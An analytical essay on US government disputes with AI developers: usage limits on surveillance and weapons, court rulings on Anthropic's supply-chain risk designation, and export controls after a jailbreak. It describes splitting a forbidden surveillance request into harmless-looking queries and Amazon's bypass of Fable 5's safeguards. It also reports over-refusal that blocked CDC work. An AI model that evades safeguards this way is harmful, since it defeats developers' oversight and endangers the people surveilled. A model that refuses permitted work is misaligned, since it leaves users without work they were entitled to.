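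### What a limit can guarantee on a classified network

An officer on a classified network might give Larch the location records of 5,000 phones that were near a protest and ask which belong to the organisers. Larch's developer prohibits using it for mass domestic surveillance.

A usage policy makes a prohibited request a breach, but the developer can object only if it finds out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's policy for defence work was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means to enforce it. A monitor inside Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. thezvi describes stronger monitoring, but the court's account was undisputed. Anthropic also told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). This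 helped its case because the government had accused it of keeping a back door, a claim the government later dropped.

The Iran war is an example of this lack of visibility. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in its bombardment. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played any part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day, he said he didn't know. He added that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits, which apply only when no human takes part in the decision.

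Contract terms give the developer a remedy once it knows of a breach. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the department broke the terms. But the evidence would probably be classified, so the company would struggle to make its case in public. The department could also dispute what the terms mean.

Larch might refuse to pick out the organisers if its maker has trained it to. The officer could then ask which phones stayed for more than an hour, which of those had been at the previous week's meeting, and where they were overnight. Each question looks like routine analysis, and Larch can't tell whether a judge has approved the work. The department can also test a new version before installing it, as Anthropic pointed out in court, and may reject one that refuses too much.

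Refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. This supports the government's complaint about reliability, but also shows that a developer can fix such a problem without giving up its limits.

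It is unclear to what extent OpenAI's military models refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The government blacked out the whole section under the same heading in the February 27 contract.

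Cloud-only deployment gives the developer more control. The model stays on servers where the developer runs filters and can update them, and OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits. It also keeps the model off devices such as drones, which rules out weapons that would need the model on board to keep working without a connection. It doesn't rule out all fully autonomous weapons, although OpenAI thinks it does, because a model in a data centre could still pick a target and send the coordinates to a weapon over a radio link. Preventing that use depends on the filters and the contract.

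Staff with security clearances can notice what a filter misses, such as an officer who splits a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless. OpenAI's contract allows its engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. But their stated job is to help the government use the system, they see only the work they are given access to, and secrecy law prevents them from telling the public what they see. The government redacted the contract's entire section on "System Oversight".

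A developer is unlikely to discover a breach by itself unless it runs its own filters and can read what they record. Training can prevent some misuse, and a contract can set penalties for it, but the company can't use either to find out what happened.

### Whether "lawful" restrains enough

The department's position holds only if existing law is an adequate limit. The law does restrict domestic surveillance. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 regulates electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes. The Posse Comitatus Act generally keeps the armed forces out of domestic law enforcement. Executive Order 12333, which a president can change, sets rules for how intelligence agencies handle information about Americans.

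These rules largely don't cover data that the government buys. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that investigators generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from its carrier. Agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't apply when they buy similar records from a data broker, as any company could. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped much of this buying, but the Senate never passed it.

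Until recently, the cost of labour provided some protection against surveillance. Suppose a broker sells a year of location records for 300,000 phones, and an analyst needs 20 hours to work out from one phone's records where its owner lives, worships and sees a doctor. Doing this for every phone would take 3,000 analysts a full year. If Larch can do it over a weekend, the same lawful purchase gives the state a file on a whole city. Amodei's argument is strongest in cases like this, where the law has not changed but the practical limit on surveillance has gone.

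OpenAI's amendment addresses this gap, but its wording is open to dispute. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army quoted by thezvi, described how a government lawyer might get around it. The lawyer could argue that "surveillance" has its FISA meaning, which concerns intercepting communications, so searching a purchased database doesn't count. The lawyer could also argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply continuing activity, so a single query about who was at a certain corner on a certain day wouldn't count either. Carson still considered the amendment an improvement if both sides applied it in good faith.

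Anthropic's limit on "mass domestic surveillance" has a similar weakness. The phrase isn't a standard term in American law, and Anthropic has not published a contractual definition, so the company and the department could disagree in good faith about whether a search of 5,000 phones is "mass".

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. A commander may satisfy the directive by deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The law of war still forbids attacks on civilians, even when the weapon chooses the target.

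This makes OpenAI's clause on weapons weaker than it first appears. The clause applies where law or policy "requires human control", and a directive that calls for appropriate judgement may seldom require control of each attack. OpenAI says its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen the limits. The contract's testing requirement cites the 2023 directive by date, which supports OpenAI's claim for that requirement. But the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and most of the lawyers whose opinions thezvi collected rejected the claim.

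So "lawful" restrains the department too little to meet either of Amodei's concerns. It leaves a large gap for bought data, and on weapons it relies heavily on a policy the department can rewrite. Parnell's assurance that the department wants neither use may be sincere, but it doesn't bind his successors.

### Pressure from staff

Employees enforced limits on military AI before companies wrote such limits into contracts. Project Maven, a Defense Department programme begun in 2017, used machine learning to identify objects in drone video. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that excluded weapons and some forms of surveillance.

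Those commitments didn't last. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google withdrew its exclusions in 2025. The protest had changed what Google did for about seven years, but the military got the capability elsewhere. Maven continued without Google, and its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, used Claude until the department removed it in 2026.

In February 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI signed its agreement at almost the same time. It strengthened the surveillance terms within days, though customers and outside lawyers were also criticising it. Some of Google's staff later objected to its classified contract, particularly the clause that denies Google a veto, but Google kept the deal.

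Staff have influence because developers compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find work elsewhere. That influence protects the public only while employees care about the issue and know what their company is doing, and most employees don't know what it does on classified work.

### A veto that answers to no voter

Hegseth turned the argument from democratic authority against Anthropic when he wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. A future head of Anthropic could drop both limits, or add one against helping to defend a particular ally, and voters could do nothing about it. Khlaaf, who does not support military AI, also worries that private companies make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". If the law lags behind technology, the democratic remedy is to persuade Congress to change the law.

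Officials also have private interests. Dellinger notes that Michael held a large amount of stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. But federal officials must disclose such holdings, and Congress can question them under oath about their decisions. A company's reasons for its limits rarely get the same scrutiny.

The word "veto" still exaggerates what one company can do. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors would take the work, and they did. The objection would have been much stronger if every developer had kept the same limits, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. The department could not then have bought any American frontier model for those purposes, and a handful of companies would in effect have made a rule for the state. Competition law makes it hard for developers to coordinate in this way. According to thezvi, OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from even consulting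 Anthropic about terms.

The government also consents to a limit when it signs a contract containing it. The department worked under Anthropic's two limits for about a year, and days after rejecting them it negotiated a restriction on purchased data with OpenAI. The democratic objection is stronger against limits that a developer adds later without asking, or trains into a model without telling the buyer. A developer that wants to answer this objection should disclose its limits before the sale and announce any change well in advance.

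Congress has been slow to take up the remedy the government's supporters recommend. A letter published by Senator Warner's office criticised Hegseth's January strategy for its "clear disregard" of proper legal oversight, but the letter doesn't bind the department. Supporters of the government can say that leaving purchased data unregulated is also a democratic result, but defenders of use limits can answer that the Senate never voted to let software profile a whole population.

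But a developer's limit is a poor substitute for a statute as protection for the public. By September 2026 the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, so Anthropic's limits no longer restrained it. A law on data the government buys would apply whichever model the department used.

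## How two courts ruled on treating a developer's limits as a security risk

In March 2026, the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Nobody in the dispute denied that the department could stop buying Anthropic's model, Claude, but Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August, a judge in California struck one down. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which was enough for the department to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

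### Two laws against tampering

Two laws let an official exclude a supplier because of the risk that an adversary may tamper with its products, without waiting for proof of harm. For example, the army may suspect, but be unable to prove, that a hostile intelligence service planted code in a network switch before the army bought it for a command post.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, comes from the defence authorisation act for 2011. Congress feared at the time that a globalised technology industry had exposed military systems to attack, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in its August ruling. The law covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons and the command of troops. Under the statute and the department's own regulations, excluding a supplier takes four steps:

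1. The under secretary for intelligence assesses the risk.
2. Senior officials use that assessment to make a joint recommendation.
3. The secretary finds in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
4. The secretary notifies committees of Congress and explains which milder measures he considered and why they would not do.

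The statute doesn't guarantee the supplier a hearing beforehand. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the ruling, presumed this was because Congress expected most targets to be foreign and to have no constitutional right to a hearing.

The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and applies to purchasing across the federal government. An agency head must make the same two findings, but must normally also notify the supplier and let it respond before deciding. If the agency head finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, they can exclude the supplier before taking those steps. The Yale Journal on Regulation described this law as rarely used.

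| | § 3252 | § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Protect military systems from hostile tampering | Protect the government's technology supply chain |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
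| Who decides | Secretary of Defense | Head of the agency |
| Findings | Exclusion is necessary; no milder measure is reasonably available | The same, plus urgency if the agency acts before hearing the supplier |
| Notice | To Congress, with reasons | To the supplier, normally before the decision |
| What it bars | The supplier's products in the department's national security systems, including through subcontractors | The supplier's products in the agency's systems and in contractors' work for it |
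| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

### The designations and the first rulings

On February 27, after Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban applied even to a parts supplier that used Claude only to answer customers' emails.

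Agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the formal reasons later, in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, the next working day. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, that its terms restricted the department beyond what the law required, and that it had become hostile in the press. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations. When he had to explain this claim to the court, he cited a December meeting at which, he said, the company's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit.

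Hegseth signed both designations on March 3, and Anthropic received two letters the next day. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not get the full determination under § 4713 until March 19, ten days after it sued.

Anthropic needed two courts because Congress created a separate route for FASCSA cases. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a supplier has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed that petition on March 9 and sued in California the same day over the § 3252 designation and the two social media directives.

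Lin ruled first, granting a preliminary injunction on March 26 that holds until a court decides the case. Her order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred agencies from carrying out the president's directive. She also blocked Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation. She left the department free to change suppliers, writing that if its concern was the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

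On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The three judges based the refusal on who would suffer more while the case went on. They accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm but gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war with Iran. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* points out that the judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful.

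The judges already disagreed at the hearing on May 19. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

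### Lin's ruling for Anthropic

In her 59-page final ruling of August 27, Lin decided the case without a trial because the two sides had no real dispute about the important facts.

Lin held first that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252. Michael had argued in his memorandum that a supplier that insists on restrictive terms gives itself an "operational veto" and is therefore a supply-chain risk. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly.

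The department's account of the danger had also changed. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions. Anthropic had meanwhile shown that it couldn't access a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested every new version first. By the summer the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version, and that the government no longer trusted the company.

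Officials had also skipped steps. Michael's office wrote the risk assessment, although the regulation assigns that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed a milder measure. The government called these errors harmless, but Lin disagreed because a proper assessment might have changed the decision.

Lin's finding of retaliation also applies to the president's directive. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without those statements. Lin pointed out that Michael, in his memorandum, listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. No official had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic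 before the quarrel became public.

The government argued that it has more freedom when it deals with its own contractors. Lin replied that a customer can end a contract, but that the government uses sovereign power when it forbids other companies to trade with Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would win even under the looser test for contractors. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

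Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, particularly because it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote control. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for his ban on all commercial activity. The government won on one constitutional claim, Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his powers, and on some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

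In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, and had filed a brief for the department in the Washington case. The uncertainty is real, but the department could have ended it by changing suppliers, as Lin's order allowed.

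### The appeals court's ruling for the department

On September 25 Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the § 4713 designation. The case depended largely on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must imply a bad motive because it ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas read it more broadly, as "arrange, operate, or control", so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ruling quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

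On this reading, a developer manipulates a model's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal of some requests from government users and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Katsas concluded that because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its terms through training, the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

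He also accepted that no milder measure would have been adequate. Reviewing the department's uses of Claude system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain, and the law let Hegseth choose to cut ties completely instead. In his view, ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

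Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years, and had kept trying to do business with it after Amodei published articles in favour of limits. Katsas rejected the claim over the missing hearing because the war with Iran began within days of the breakdown and Anthropic could contest the decision afterwards. The company did contest it, but Hegseth did not change his mind.

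Henderson dissented, applying the familiar rule that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. She would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deliberate subversion or deception. She wrote that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product is not such a threat. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

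### Whether the supplier's motive should matter

Katsas has a good argument from the history of the two laws. Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in 2011, but "any person" and "manipulate" in a 2018 law on a similar subject, and courts usually assume that such changes are deliberate. The result also makes some practical sense, since a soldier whose system stops working is in equal danger whether a spy or a safety policy caused it.

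But "arrange, operate, or control" is a very broad meaning for "manipulate" when the word follows a list of wrongful acts. If a bank forbids its staff to "steal, forge or otherwise manipulate" records, nobody would think the rule covers a clerk who alphabetizes them. On Katsas's reading, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage, because anyone who sabotages a product also changes its design or operation. The definition also does little to separate dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, since every software company arranges the design of what it sells.

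An official must show that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder is reasonably available. These required findings could still narrow the law, but they did little to narrow it here. Lin found no discussion of any alternative in the record for the § 3252 designation, which the same secretary made on the same day. Katsas accepted the choice of a clean break. Judges have reason to be cautious about such choices in wartime, but a broad definition and lenient review of the findings leave most of the decision to the secretary.

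A milder measure might have left at least one gap. If the department had only ended its own contract, Claude could still have reached the department inside another company's product. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with a barred supplier. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it might not cover ordinary versions of Claude. The department could have closed the gap with a term in its new contracts, though it would have had to negotiate that term with each supplier.

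The two courts also viewed the technical risk differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not change an installed model, while Katsas focused on what it might train into the next one. Both were right on these points, so the remaining danger was a refusal that the department's tests would miss. Suppose a new version of the imaginary model Larch refuses one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. A test with 1,000 such requests has about a 90% chance of finding no refusals, and the first may then occur in combat.

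That danger exists with every developer's models, as the government accepted in California. Anthropic differed from other developers in having announced its limits. Henderson's position is more convincing, because a buyer that knows about a limit can test for it, plan around it or buy something else. The evidence of actual refusals was also weak. The best-documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved only the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had largely fixed it. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

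The judges drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from much the same events. Katsas's explanation fits Hegseth's ultimatum, which concerned a contract term rather than a newspaper interview. It fits less well with the government's claim to Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If signing would not have removed the risk, the refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation. The government could answer that a company willing to sign would have been easier to trust. But Michael's memorandum lists the company's statements to the press as a reason, which makes Lin's view of the motive more persuasive.

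### How both rulings stand

The two courts ruled on separate government actions, and neither was reviewing the other. The government had made this point before the September ruling, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Section 3252 requires a bad motive, and Katsas acknowledged that Lin could reasonably find none, but he held that § 4713 does not require one. The rulings conflict more directly on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and should have heard the company before acting, but Katsas rejected both claims.

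The Department of Defense can keep Claude out of its systems and out of work that contractors do for it. Agencies are barred from enforcing the president's directive, so a civilian agency can choose Claude. Contractors can also use Claude for business unrelated to the government, because Hegseth's wider ban is void. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that one government win was enough to cause difficulties for everyone who relies on Anthropic's models.

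On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every contractor, and that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own decisions on fair procedure. One of those decisions, which Lin had relied on, came five weeks before the September ruling and held that the Department of Defense should have given Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. The majority treated Anthropic's case differently mainly on the ground that it was urgent.

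Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

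### What contractors have to do

The ban applies to contractors through their own contracts rather than directly through the September ruling, mostly under a standard Federal Acquisition Regulation clause, FAR 52.204-30. The clause may require a contractor to find where it uses Anthropic's products in government work, including inside other companies' software, report those uses and end them. Many defence contractors have also received requests to certify that they don't use Claude. Their wording varies, so a company that signs one carelessly could promise more than the law requires.

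The clause covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract". Suppose a firm writes supply software for the Army. Its programmers can't use Claude to write that software, but its marketing team can still use Claude to advertise to private customers. It is unclear whether the ban covers a Claude-based tool that the firm's accountants use to prepare invoices for all its customers, including the Army. National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid such questions.

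### Removing Claude from the military

On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days. Staff and contractors resisted. They told Military Times that Claude was better than the alternatives (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026), and some worked slowly, hoping the dispute would end. Officials went back to Excel for some searches of large datasets. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

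The hardest case was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, because Palantir had built many of its workflows with Claude's coding tool. The department missed its deadline. On September 11, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department would soon move its classified work, and on October 5 the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, citing the BBC, reported that the department was still using Claude the week before for intelligence work and to support operations against Iran.

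The department thus relied on a product it had called an urgent danger for seven months of wartime. It could hardly have switched off a targeting platform overnight, and the difficulty of replacing Claude supports its complaint about depending on one supplier's terms. But the slow removal weakens the reason for denying Anthropic a hearing. If Claude could stay in use until October, the department could probably have waited a few weeks in March to hear the company's reply, which would have corrected the mistake about remote control.

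### What the ruling means for other suppliers

Katsas's reasoning applies to any American company that builds limits into its technology. OpenAI runs its own filters on classified work, which gives it more control over a working system than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI also manipulates its product under the majority's definition. The department has not designated OpenAI because it is satisfied with the company's terms, but a future secretary might not be.

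The reasoning also applies outside AI. National Law Review notes that a cloud company able to cut off a customer for not paying could count as a risk, as could any developer that sends out software updates. Those two examples cover a large part of the software industry. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, but that example goes too far because the law concerns information technology.

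The possibility of designation also changes the bargaining over use limits. Suppose the department pays Larch's maker $40 million a year, and defence contractors pay it another $200 million for use in military projects. The company would give up to $100 million a year to avoid accepting an any-lawful-use term. It would refuse the term if it lost only the department's contract, but it would sign if refusing also brought a designation, because it would then stand to lose $240 million. The department may get this result without ever designating the company.

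A developer can lower its risk by keeping its limits in the contract, leaving extra refusals out of the government's version, and giving the department plenty of time to test. It can't remove the risk by declining to sell to the military, because another contractor may build on its model. The ruling also gives developers a reason to say less about their limits, since Anthropic's openness about its limits became evidence against the company. If developers said less, the department would know less about the models it buys.

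Other appeals courts are unlikely to correct the majority's reading, because Congress sends these challenges to the D.C. Circuit. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court takes the case, any change would have to come from Congress. It could restore the older law's limit by replacing "any person" with "an adversary".

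## The case for stopping a model with national security powers

A supply-chain designation keeps a model out of government work, but everyone else can still use it. Supporters of national security powers want the executive to be able to withdraw a dangerous model from everyone, at least temporarily.

Supporters' main argument is speed. A developer can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, and if somebody finds a way around its safeguards, others can copy the method within hours. Congress usually needs months to pass a law. A judge can act overnight but has to see evidence, which may come from a spy or an intercepted message that an intelligence agency won't reveal. Executive branch officials can read that evidence and sign an order the same evening. They can restore access if the order was a mistake, but they can't undo the harm if a hostile state has already learned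 of a flaw in a power grid.

The US government first acted on this view in June 2026, when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against dangerous cyber tasks. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

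Security officials were already uneasy about who was using an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to The Washington Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

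On June 11 Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, told White House officials, and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that his researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it until further notice to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick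 threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order also covered its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that checking the people who log in would not have been enough, because business customers had connected the models to internal tools and automated agents that foreign staff might use. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, though its other models stayed available.

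### How serious the bypass was

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the flaws minor and previously known in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It distinguished narrow bypasses, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It thought every developer's safeguards were vulnerable to narrow bypasses, so a policy of recalling models over them would stop almost all releases.

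David Sacks, a White House adviser and venture capitalist, gave the administration's side on June 13. He said that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. He also argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious (Tom's Hardware (2026), in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

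Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's later tests also supported its position. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration.

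But Anthropic was judging what had already got past the safeguards, while officials worried about what the safeguards were still blocking. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and an official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Someone who learns of a flaw in a model's safeguards on Thursday night can't be sure by Friday how much more it could let through.

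That uncertainty can justify a temporary stop even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a bypass of the imaginary model Larch will lead to a $20 billion attack within two weeks. The expected loss is $400 million, so a shutdown that costs Larch's users $150 million is worthwhile. But if nine in ten would-be attackers could do the same damage with another model, the shutdown prevents only $40 million of expected loss, which is less than it costs. Anthropic's comparison with other models was therefore important, and officials needed to test it early.

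There may have been another reason for the order. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the bypass. If the suspicion rested on secret intelligence, it would be the best argument for acting on evidence the company could not see. Without such intelligence, the public evidence supports a brief precaution better than 18 days of controls.

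### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by the Sunday. According to press accounts of the talks, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts consider impossible for any current model to meet.

Lutnick made a first exception on June 26, after deciding that safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners". He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

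He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the conditions included a promise to detect and deal with security risks proactively. Anthropic also publicly promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, quick warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

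The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding work. The government therefore accepted a good but imperfect fix, along with closer cooperation. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to his department's new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger of the models reaching the wrong users. Neither he nor Anthropic published a test that another developer could apply to its own model.

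### The statute and the regulations

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS has often used "is-informed" letters, typically to tell a chip company that it needs a licence to sell to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

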